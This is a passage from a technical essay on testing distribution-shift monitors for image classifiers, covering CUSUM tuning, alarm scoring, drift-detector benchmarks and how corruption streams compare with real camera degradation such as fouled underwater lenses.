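| 0.05 | 84.0 | 89 | 45 | about 7,000 | about 120 |

A tester who used only the sudden jump would choose k = 0.5, because it raises the alarm 65 images sooner than k = 0.05 and avoids about 33 errors. On the slow drift, the same choice leads to nearly 1,300 more errors than k = 0.05. The drop in accuracy exceeds a 5-point tolerance at image 10,000, but the monitor tuned on the sudden jump raises its alarm about 14,000 images later.

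However, the cause is the size of the jump used for tuning, not its suddenness. A designer who tuned on sudden jumps of 0.1 would set k to 0.05 and get the monitor that does best on the slow drift. The same applies to a CUSUM on labelled errors. If the test stream jumps from clean images to severity 5 and accuracy falls from 76% to 26%, the usual rule sets the allowance to half the drop, or 25 percentage points. On the planned decline of 10 points per 10,000 images, the sum would then not start to trend upward until after 25,000 images. Basing the allowance on the 5-point tolerance gives 2.5 points, and the trend starts after 2,500 images.

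Published calculations for faster drifts show the same pattern. Knoth's documentation for the R function *xDcusum.arl* reproduces average delays that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009. Each of the three settings below gives a false alarm about every 1,730 observations.

| Drift per observation (standard deviations) | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 412 | 470 |
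| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| 1 | 4.63 | 3.80 | 3.45 |

The monitor with the smallest allowance detects slow drifts the soonest and fast drifts the latest. Even the slowest drift in this table is 50 times as fast as the one in the worked example.

### Why not always use a small allowance?

A small allowance requires an accurate reference average. The average of 500 clean scores has a standard error of 0.045, which is almost as large as an allowance of 0.05. If the reference average is too low by that amount, then by Siegmund's formula false alarms come about every 10,000 images instead of every million. With an allowance of 0.5, the same error results in a false alarm about every 370,000 images. A designer who wants to detect slow decline therefore needs thousands of clean images as well as a small allowance.

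Designers often set k to half a standard deviation and h to four, according to Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*. They monitored simulated daily batches of 100 radiology images. For CT scans, the daily share of images in the wrong orientation jumped from 0–1% to 3–5% halfway through the test, and CUSUM raised an alarm within two days. With the standard values, each sum raises a false alarm about every 340 observations, by Siegmund's formula. That is tolerable for daily averages, but a monitor that scored each image separately could raise several false alarms a week at 100 images a day.

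Drift-detection researchers call CUSUM the Page–Hinkley test. Franck and colleagues point out that these researchers most often subtract the average of all observations so far, not a fixed clean average. That running average hides part of a slow drift, as a moving reference does.

### Six scores for an alarm

You can't judge whether a monitor is useful from a single delay figure. The scores below cover what an operator needs to know, and a tester can calculate all of them from the alarm time and the planned stream.

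| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False alarms | share of clean streams with at least one alarm, and separately the share of harmless-shift streams |
| Missed declines | share of runs that reach the shift without an earlier alarm and then end without one |
| Delay from onset | number of images from the first corrupted one to the alarm |
| Delay from tolerance | number of images from the point where the accuracy loss passes the tolerance to the alarm |
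| Severity at alarm | corruption severity of the image that triggers the alarm |
| Extra errors before alarm | sum of the expected accuracy losses on all images from onset to alarm |

The calibrated accuracy curve gives the expected loss on each image. The tester can check this by counting errors on the corrupted images and subtracting errors on clean copies of the same photographs.

The choice of score can determine whether gradual shift looks harder than abrupt shift. Suppose a monitor with a fixed reference raises an alarm 400 images after a jump to severity 5, and 6,000 images after onset on the gradual stream that loses 10 points of accuracy per 10,000 images. Measured from onset, the alarm on the gradual stream takes 15 times as long. But it comes at severity 1 instead of 5, and the classifier has made 180 extra errors instead of 200. Measured from when the loss reaches a 5-point tolerance,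 the delay is 1,000 images on the gradual stream and still 400 after the jump, which passes the tolerance immediately.

On the same gradual stream, the monitor with the shorter average delay can also allow more errors. If monitor A always raises its alarm after 8,000 images, it allows 320 extra errors. If monitor B raises its alarm after 5,000 images in half of the runs and after 10,500 in the other half, its average delay is only 7,750 images, but it allows an average of 338 extra errors because errors accumulate faster late in the decline. Reporting the spread of alarm times shows such differences.

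An alarm raised before accuracy loss reaches the tolerance has a negative delay from tolerance. It may be an early warning or an unnecessary interruption, depending on whether the decline continues. The tester should report the share of such alarms and add a stream whose accuracy loss rises to 4 points and stays there. With k = 0.05 in the worked example, the median alarm comes at a loss of about 3.5 points, so this monitor would often raise an alarm on that stream.

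### Time limits and combined scores

Benchmarks for drift detectors usually count an alarm as correct only if it comes within a set time, and how they set that limit matters more for gradual shift. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) starts the limit at the onset of the drift. Alarms outside the limit count as false, and alarms after the first one within it count as repeats. If the limit were 5,000 images on the planned decline, an alarm at image 5,500 would count as a false alarm plus a missed drift, although it comes only 500 images after accuracy passes the tolerance.

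*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) starts the time limit at the end of the transition, so every alarm during the transition counts as correct. In a decline spread over 50,000 images, this accepts an alarm at image 40,000, when accuracy has fallen to 36%. The paper measures the delay from the start of the transition but divides it by the time allowed after the transition ends. On a gradual stream, a late but accepted alarm can therefore score above 1, which the paper gives as the maximum.

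Combined scores can hide serious failures. An older one, the mean time ratio, is the average time between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, multiplied by the share of drifts detected. Iovine and colleagues calculated it for three detectors on one gradual stream. One of them, DDM, scored best (29.6) with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, even though it missed 70% of the drifts. With a decision tree, it scored worst (1.1). The ratio is also undefined for detectors that raise fewer than two false alarms, which may include the most reliable ones.

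Iovine and colleagues propose scoring a detector by multiplying the share of drifts it detects, the share of its alarms that are correct, and one minus its normalised delay. The score always lies between 0 and 1. The second factor depends on how many drifts the stream contains. A detector with one false alarm and one correct alarm scores 0.5 on that factor, whether the stream has a thousand images or a million. Operators can more easily interpret the number of false alarms per image or per month.

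### Runs without a usable delay

Leaving out the runs without an alarm makes an insensitive monitor look fast. Suppose one monitor detects 60 of 100 declines, with an average delay of 4,000 images, and another detects all 100 after 7,000 images on average. The first looks better if the average covers only detected declines. If each stream continues for 50,000 images after onset, a missed decline means a delay of at least 50,000, so the first monitor's average is at least

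0.6 × 4,000 + 0.4 × 50,000 = 22,400 images.

This figure depends on when the test ends, so every monitor needs the same end point. The median is less sensitive to the end point. If more than half of the runs end in an alarm, the tester can rank the missed runs last and take the middle value. The count of extra errors also needs to include missed runs, each with all the extra errors made by the end of the stream.

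If a monitor raises a false alarm before the shift begins, it has already stopped by onset, so the run gives no detection delay. The tester should count the false alarm and calculate delays only from runs that reach the shift without one. This removes few runs if the false-alarm rate is low, but if the rate is high, the remaining runs are an unrepresentative sample and their delays are a poor measure of how quickly the monitor detects the shift.

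Chance alarms also distort delays on very slow declines. Knoth's documentation includes results by Gan from 1992 for k = 0.25 and h = 8. When the average score rises by only 0.0001 per observation, the average delay is 475 observations. By Siegmund's formula, this monitor would raise a false alarm about every 740 observations without any drift, so many of its alarms during the decline must be due to chance. To account for this, the tester can also measure the delay on a clean stream, counting from the image where the decline would have begun. Alarms are evidence of detection only to the extent that they come earlier on the declining stream than on the clean one.

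### Comparisons of sudden and gradual shift

Scores were lower on gradual drift in both benchmarks above. Iovine and colleagues ran ten detectors with default settings on 16 datasets, and most of the gradual datasets were at the difficult end of their ranking. Part of this difference could come from the time limit. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven tabular datasets and simulated gradual drift by changing a rising share of rows. Most had lower median scores on gradual drift than on abrupt.

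The detectors also ranked differently on abrupt and gradual drift. When Cerqueira and colleagues removed rows with high values of one variable, a moving-average detector called GMA had an average rank of 9.0 on abrupt drift but 3.9 on gradual drift, the best of all 14. When they shuffled the variables, the average rank of ADWIN, which compares older and newer parts of a window of adjustable length, worsened from 7.6 on abrupt drift to 11.2 on gradual drift. A tester who chose a detector from the abrupt results alone could therefore choose badly for gradual drift.

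*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tested a new monitor, PITMonitor, and seven existing detectors on labeled synthetic tabular data. PITMonitor records where each true value falls within the model's predicted distribution, as a number between 0 and 1. It then bets on the ranks of these numbers, as a conformal test martingale does. The model was a neural network that predicted a numerical value, so the test involved neither images nor classification.

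Each of the 10,000 streams had 2,500 samples before the shift and 2,500 after its onset. The "gradual" version had a 500-sample transition that drew from the old and new distributions with equal probability, so it had an intermediate stage but no steady increase. The "expanding" version was closer to a growing shift, with three sudden changes that each affected a larger region of the inputs. The table leaves out HDDM_W, which raised false alarms in 90.5% of runs. Delays are averages over runs with a true alarm.

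| Detector | False alarms (%) | True alarms (%), abrupt / gradual / expanding | Delay (samples), abrupt / gradual / expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8 | 96.2 / 96.2 / 96.2 | 77 / 189 / 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9 | 99.1 / 99.1 / 99.1 | 27 / 27 / 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0 | 94.0 / 94.0 / 52.5 | 60 / 168 / 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2 | 90.8 / 90.0 / 22.0 | 405 / 666 / 2,050 |
| EDDM | 91.3 | 8.7 / 8.7 / 1.6 | 344 / 562 / 1,759 |
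| KSWIN | about 97 | 2.9 / 2.8 / 2.8 | 16 / 172 / 656 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6 | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 1 / 6 / 70 |

Each run stopped at its first alarm, so a false alarm ruled out a true one. PITMonitor's true and false alarm rates add up to 100%, so it detected the shift in every run that had no false alarm. HDDM_A, which tests whether the average error has risen, was slightly faster than PITMonitor on the abrupt and gradual shifts. But it missed the expanding shift in 41.5% of runs, a weakness that the abrupt test did not reveal. Page–Hinkley has the shortest delays in the table, but they come from only 0.4% of the runs.

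ADWIN did best in all three versions. Its delay was 27 samples on both the abrupt and gradual shifts, probably because the software library checks for change only every 32 samples by default. The first check after sample 2,500 comes at sample 2,528, and both shifts were apparently large enough to detect at that check. This test therefore can't measure how much the gradual transition slowed ADWIN down.

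PITMonitor took 25 times as long to detect expanding shifts as abrupt ones, but the paper doesn't report how much accuracy the model had lost at each stage. In another test, with three stages of increasing strength, PITMonitor's estimate of when the change began was closer to the strongest stage than to the onset in 9,629 of 10,000 runs. Much of the delay may therefore have passed while the model had lost only a little accuracy. The existing detectors used default settings with very different false-alarm rates, so the results don't show whether tuning on one kind of shift harms performance on another.

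### Window size and waiting time

Abrupt tests can also bias the choice of how many images a monitor uses at once. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested shift detectors on others. In one pairing, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small standard network, fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They applied eight tests from two software libraries to windows of 16, 32 and 64 images.

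The shifts were all abrupt, and the tests generally detected them more often with larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test, which compares cumulative distributions, already had high detection rates with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance between histograms detected few shifts in small windows and improved as the windows grew. Larger windows take longer to fill, but the researchers measured only the computing time after a window was full, because filling time depends on how quickly images arrive.

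Waiting for a window to fill leads to far more errors after a severe abrupt shift than during a slow decline. After a sudden loss of 50 points, the classifier makes about 32 extra errors while a window of 64 images fills. During a decline of 10 points per 10,000 images, accuracy falls by only 0.064 points over the same number of images. A tester who minimised delay on severe abrupt shifts would favour small windows, although a slow decline leaves time for windows of hundreds or thousands of images. The tester has to set the false-alarm rate per stream, not per window, for these larger windows too.

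### A cross-tuning experiment

None of these comparisons tunes a monitor on one kind of shift and tests it on the other. An experiment that does so needs the matched streams described earlier and the following steps:

1. **Separate the data.** Use some corruptions for tuning and hold out others for the final test, with at least one from each of the four ImageNet-C groups. Use different photographs for tuning and testing.
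2. **Fix the false-alarm rate.** For every candidate setting, adjust the alarm threshold until 5% of clean streams contain an alarm. For streams of 50,000 images, this corresponds to about one false alarm per million images.
3. **Tune four versions of each monitor.** Choose the remaining settings on severe abrupt shifts, mild abrupt shifts, gradual shifts, or an equal mixture of abrupt and gradual ones. Always minimise the same score, such as extra errors before the alarm, and include the runs without an alarm.
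4. **Test every version on every kind of stream.** Include abrupt shifts of several sizes and declines of 10 points per 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images. Add new clean streams, harmless shifts and the stream that stops at a loss of 4 points.

In the second step, measured false-alarm rates matter more than stated ones. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) shows that some detectors with a formal limit on false alarms operate at rates orders of magnitude below it. Such a detector would look slower than one that runs at its limit, even if both were equally sensitive at the same actual rate. After tuning, the tester has to check the rate again on new streams, because choosing the best of many settings favours those that had few false alarms by luck.

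Holding out corruptions prevents the tester from tuning a monitor to the peculiarities of one type, such as Gaussian noise. Cerqueira and colleagues similarly chose each detector's settings on six datasets and tested them on the seventh. Most detectors had better median scores than with their default settings, and the gains were larger on abrupt drift. For an even mixture in the third step, the tester should first divide each score by the best value the monitor reaches on that kind of stream. Otherwise, in the CUSUM example, a simple average of extra errors would depend almost entirely on the slow drift, because its figures are so much larger.

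The claim would gain support if a monitor tuned on abrupt shifts missed more declines or allowed clearly more extra errors on held-out gradual streams than the same monitor tuned on gradual shifts. The difference should also grow as the decline slows. If tuning on mild abrupt shifts worked as well as tuning on gradual ones, the problem would be the size of the shifts used for tuning, as in the CUSUM example.

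The claim would be wrong for a monitor if tuning on abrupt shifts caused no meaningful loss at any tested speed. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough to show this, because the test may have had too few runs to detect a loss. The tester should decide beforehand what loss would matter, such as 10% more extra errors, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. Because all versions share the same photographs, the tester should compute the interval from the differences within each run.

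If every version does badly on gradual streams, including the one tuned on them, the problem is the monitor's design. A short moving reference could cause this, and so could a running average after a long clean phase. Better tuning would not be enough, so the operator would have to change the reference, the averaging or the monitor itself.

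## How closely corruption streams resemble real slow decline

Corruption streams can show which monitor works best on slowly worsening ImageNet photographs, but an operator needs one that works on a particular camera, whose pictures change for several reasons at once and sometimes improve again. The streams give precise measurements of detection delays and false alarms but little evidence about changes that no corruption function imitates.

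### What a tester gains from a corruption stream

In a corruption stream, the tester knows when the shift began, how severe it is at every image and whether each prediction is correct. They can also rerun the stream with new photographs or change only its speed.

*Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2023) introduces a collection of images spanning 47 consecutive months. It notes that drift in real-world data lacks exact start and end times, and that such data usually mix several types of drift.

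When the onset of drift is uncertain, a monitor's score can change considerably with the assumed date. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) evaluates a monitor with a fixed threshold on the same 713 windows of a medical image stream under four assumptions about when the drift began. With the earliest onset, the monitor missed 27 windows. It missed 20 when the onset was set 7 days later and 12 when it was set 15 days later. With the onset set 30 days later, it missed none, but three of its alarms then counted as false.

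### What the streams leave out

Most ImageNet-C streams apply one corruption at a time, whereas a real camera can deteriorate in several ways at once. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) lists causes for car cameras, including weather, ageing electronics, parts loosened by vibration, scratches and dirt. The paired corruptions in Continually Changing Corruptions are closer to this, but still cover only two causes.

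Different causes can also look alike. According to *CleanCam*, a dataset of pictures from cameras in fish tanks, cloudy water and a dirty camera window can be hard to tell apart in a single frame. Only the dirty window needs cleaning, so the operator may not know what to do even when an alarm is correct.

Real conditions also improve again after they worsen. *Seasons in Drift* uses eight months of footage from a thermal surveillance camera at one location. The performance of the detection algorithms it tests correlated most strongly with temperature, humidity, the day/night cycle and the amount of activity in the scene. A monitor whose reference set was collected only in daylight might raise an alarm every evening.

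Streams that only get worse don't show how quickly a monitor returns to normal. With an allowance of 0.05, a CUSUM that has reached 500 takes about 10,000 clean images to return to zero. An operator who cleaned the lens would keep getting alarms for most of that time.

A change in the mix of classes, which matched streams hold constant, can change accuracy by itself. *A low-cost, long-term underwater camera trap network coupled with deep residual learning* (Bilodeau, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) describes a ResNet-50 trained to sort pictures from reef cameras into those with and without fish. It was right on 98.3% of the empty pictures but only 72.9% of those with fish. Fish appeared in 22.5% of the test pictures, so overall accuracy was 92.5%. If fish appeared in half of them, accuracy would fall almost 7 points to 85.6%, even if the lens stayed clean.

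Shuffled photographs also lack the similarity between neighbouring images that a fixed camera produces. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, which fades geometrically with distance. The variance of a window's average is then

(1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 19

times as large as for independent scores, and a window of 500 images carries about as much information as 26 independent ones. The windowed test described earlier, with its threshold of three standard errors, would raise an alarm on almost half of all clean windows instead of one in 370. A monitor with an excellent false-alarm rate on shuffled photographs could therefore be unusable on video.

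Finally, the meaning of a label can change. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, lists an updated disease definition as one reason a model's performance may decay. Corrupted photographs keep their original labels, so testing on them doesn't penalize a monitor that can't detect such a change.

### Yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013

Koebler and colleagues tested their incremental estimator on a real shift as well as on corruptions. They trained a small network to classify American yearbook portraits as male or female, using pictures from 1930 to 1934. They then used the 1935 portraits as the labelled starting batch and followed the network's accuracy from 1936 to 2013.

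Accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, then fell sharply and partly recovered by 1996. Fashions in portraits mostly change slowly, so in this case slow change in real images didn't cause a steady fall in accuracy. Koebler and colleagues suggest hairstyles as one cause, because many male students around 1980 wore their hair much as female students had around 1930.

Of the estimators tested, only the incremental one, which passes labels from batch to batch, tracked the fall. It tracked the recovery only when it could request new labels, probably because wrong matches from the years of the fall had carried over into later batches.

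The confidence-based estimates probably failed because a network can be confidently wrong, as with the rotated digits. Long hair on a male student, for example, is a clear but misleading cue. Streams of blur or noise may not reveal this weakness. A monitor that tracks the average error since deployment would also have reacted late, because including the 30 years of level accuracy would have made the fall look smaller.

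Koebler and colleagues also checked whether the portraits met the smoothness assumption behind their error bound. They estimated the assumption's constants from 100 portraits per step. The resulting bound had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual error, so it is a rough guide to when the estimator will be wrong. Computing it requires the correct labels at every step, so an operator could use it on an old, labelled recording but not on a live stream.

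### Generated snow at continuous strengths

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, use a diffusion model to produce more realistic shifts than ImageNet-C's, at any strength. A diffusion model creates a picture by removing noise from a random pattern step by step, guided by a text description. To control the strength of a shift, Dünkel and colleagues add a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, to the model:

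θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA.

Here θ stands for the model's original weights and s for the strength of the shift. The adapter learns the difference between two descriptions, such as "toucan" and "toucan in heavy snow". At s = 0 the model draws an ordinary toucan, and as s increases, more snow appears. The first noise-removal steps determine the layout of the picture, so the adapter is active only during the last 75% of the steps. This keeps the same toucan in roughly the same place as the snow gets heavier.

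The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Six are weather or airborne particles (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm), and eight are styles such as cartoons and paintings. The published set has five strengths plus the unshifted pictures, with 32,028 images at each level. Testers can use the published adapters to generate the strengths in between.

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and recorded each picture's failure point, the lowest shift strength at which a classifier mislabels it. Failures built up gradually under snow, but most failures under the cartoon style occurred around a strength of 1.5. For paintings, the pattern depended on the classifier. Failures of DeiT3, a Vision Transformer with a modern training method, built up gradually, while those of the convolutional network ConvNeXt rose sharply at 1.5. A tester therefore needs to measure each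 classifier's accuracy curve under realistic shifts as well as under corruptions.

Generated pictures introduce their own errors. A strong adapter can distort an object until it no longer belongs to its class, and a classifier that correctly rejects the label then appears to fail. Dünkel and colleagues run four similarity checks on each picture and remove it if at least two flag it. On pictures labelled by people, this removed 88% of the wrong-class images and 12% of the good ones. An older filter that compares pictures only with text removed 90% of the wrong-class images but also 36% of the good ones. The older filter discarded many difficult but valid pictures, which made the loss of accuracy look smaller than it was.

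A user study found that about 1% of the images in the filtered benchmark still show the wrong class. This is harmless if those images are spread evenly across the six levels. If they were all at the strongest level, they would make up about 6% of that level's images and could alone push the measured error past a 5-point tolerance.

Even without a shift, generated pictures differ from photographs. Dünkel and colleagues adjusted the text descriptions to match ImageNet more closely, which raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted pictures from 68% to 74%, but they acknowledge some bias may remain. The pictures in the clean phase and the reference set should therefore also be generated, at s = 0. The adapters can also change more than the intended feature, because the models behind them learned from biased data. For example, if snowy pictures in the training data often showed mountains, mountains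 might appear along with the snow.

To compare generated weather with real weather, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs with labelled weather conditions. The model's accuracy on the generated pictures stayed near 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, most steeply for fog. Even at 3.0, it remained higher than on OOD-CV's real bad-weather photographs. The researchers suspect those photographs also differ in quality, size and noise. If so, the generated stream isolates the effect of the weather but underestimates the total loss of accuracy an operator would see.

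### Synthetic corruption and natural shift

An older study found only a weak link between robustness to synthetic corruptions and robustness to natural changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They wanted to separate robustness from general quality, because a model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on new ones too. Their measure, effective robustness, is

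ρ = (accuracy under the shift) − (accuracy expected from a standard model that is equally good on ordinary images).

The natural shift in the main comparison was ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set. Among models with special robustness training or extra training data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which means it explained about 6% of the variation. But ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, not degraded ones, so the result doesn't show that artificial blur is a poor substitute for real lens blur.

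*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It compares their performance on the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 with their performance on real photographs taken in snow, fog, rain and darkness. The table shows how closely the two agreed across networks.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
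|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | all conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well, but synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The average correlation isn't comparable with the much weaker one from 2020, because Agnihotri and colleagues used raw performance. Part of their correlation may come from networks that are better in all conditions, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed.

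Both studies compare networks, and a corruption that ranks networks correctly could still rank monitors wrongly. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) reports that its camera-health score for driver-assistance systems had a correlation of 0.73 with an object detector's performance under sensor noise, but only 0.25 when something covered part of the lens. Testing that monitor only on noise would therefore overstate how well it works on a dirty lens.

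It's safer to judge how closely a corruption matches real decline by comparing the corrupted images with a few real ones from the failing camera than by relying on the corruption's name. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) shows that collections can use different blur models and severity scales for what looks like the same effect.

### Measured decline in deployed cameras

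Underwater cameras provide some of the clearest real examples of slow decline, because algae and animals gradually grow over their windows. In *Tracking Fish Abundance by Underwater Image Recognition*, Marini, Fanelli and colleagues (2018) trained a fish detector on pictures a seabed camera took in 2012 and tested it on 10,961 pictures from 2013. People counted the fish in each test picture and rated the growth on the window from 0 to 3.

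With little or no growth and clear water, the correlation between automatic and manual counts was 0.78. It fell below 0.60 only at the highest growth rating. When the window was clean, cloudy water never lowered the correlation below 0.75. As in the yearbook experiment, much of the visible change did little harm. The training pictures already included some growth, which probably made the detector less sensitive to it.

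These figures exclude pictures with image errors, pictures taken while the camera was aimed wrongly, and a few very crowded scenes. Including them lowered the correlation for a clean window from 0.78 to 0.57, about as much as heavy growth did. So the camera had both gradual and sudden problems, and a monitor suited to only one kind would have missed much of the trouble.

Bilodeau and colleagues' reef cameras, which took a picture every 15 minutes in daylight off the coast of Belize, deteriorated faster. The pictures remained good enough to identify fish for a median of two months, although some cameras lasted only one month and others four or five. Growth on the housing reduced the number of fish detected and the classifier's accuracy. Cameras beside a coral patch stayed much clearer than those in the surrounding seagrass because reef fish ate the algae. Identical cameras on the same reef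 can therefore need test streams that degrade at very different rates.

A decline that takes months can span only a few thousand images. The longest-running reef cameras took about 7,500 pictures in five months. At that rate, the median camera took only about 3,000 before its window was too overgrown, and collecting a reference set of 1,000 images would have taken 20 days, a third of its useful life. A video camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,000 images in under two minutes. The tester should therefore calculate the length of a stream from the camera's picture rate and how long its lens is expected to stay clean.

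In both cases, the degradation probably reduced accuracy more than the reported figures show. People assigned labels by looking at the degraded pictures, so a fish hidden behind algae counted as absent, and a classifier that missed it could count as correct. In a corruption stream, the label comes from the clean original, so the same miss would count as an error. The reef classifier's accuracy of 92.5% also excludes the 32% of pictures that the researchers judged unusable.

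Evidence from medical scanners is less direct. A joint statement by radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, tells users to expect the performance of fixed models to decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes decline as a risk rather than a certainty. It cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions that this is not an estimate for pathology tools. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* illustrates slow and stepwise decline with a schematic but gives no measurements. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examines a sudden change, a software update to ultrasound equipment, after which some breast cancer models still performed well and others did not.

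Slow physical drift doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Image reconstruction through a multimode fiber with a simple neural network architecture* describes a laboratory experiment in which networks reconstructed pictures of digits sent through an optical fibre, which heat and movement can slightly deform. During the 235 hours after training, a digit classifier's accuracy fluctuated but didn't steadily fall.

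### Combining synthetic and recorded streams

A sensible first step is to use corruption streams to reject monitors that miss known declines or allow too many extra errors. The tester then runs the remaining monitors on recordings, mainly to see how they handle daily cycles, consecutive images that look alike, and changes in what the camera records.

The recordings must stay in time order. *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for electronic noses, whose sensors also drift, explains that random splits put samples from nearly the same time in both the training and test sets, which hides the drift. It uses separate weeks for training and testing and never puts the same patient in both sets. For cameras, the equivalent is to tune on earlier months, test on later ones and keep each camera in only one of the two sets.

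*LTDv2* (2025) is a possible source of recordings. It contains more than a million thermal surveillance frames from nine months, with almost 7 million labelled objects in four classes and weather data for each clip. One track of ChaLearn's *2022 Seasons in Drift Challenge at ECCV* (2022), which used the same kind of data, limited training to data from February and tested models across time. These data are for object detection, so testing an image classifier would require cropping out the labelled objects first.

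A tester can also add corruption to a real recording by taking a labelled stretch from a period when the lens was clean, keeping the frames in order and raising the severity from a chosen moment. The tester then knows the onset, severity and labels, and the stream keeps the daily cycle and the similarity between neighbouring frames. Running the monitor on the same stretch without corruption shows which alarms the recording itself causes. With access to the camera, the tester can also add small, weighed doses of dust to the lens and photograph the same labelled objects after each dose.

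If a monitor does well on shuffled photographs but badly on the recording, the tester can add the features that the synthetic stream lacks one at a time, first varying the class mix and then adding a daily cycle, to see when the results get worse. If a real decline in a recording has no clear onset, the tester should calculate the detection delay from several plausible onset dates. Measuring from the point where labelled accuracy leaves the tolerance avoids much of this problem, provided there are enough labels to locate that point.

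A few recordings can't establish a low false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises no false alarms on ten independent recordings, its true rate could still be as high as 26% per recording, at 95% confidence. The corruption streams are still better for estimating this rate because the tester can repeat them hundreds of times, as long as their neighbouring images are as similar to each other as those from the camera.

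Neither kind of stream prepares a monitor for a future change in what the labels mean, so the operator also needs some new labels after deployment. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI reported as normal. This finds missed disease and can reveal that the AI still applies an outdated definition. If no human reviewed any of a classifier's predictions before they were used, the operator would need to label a random sample from every class it predicts.
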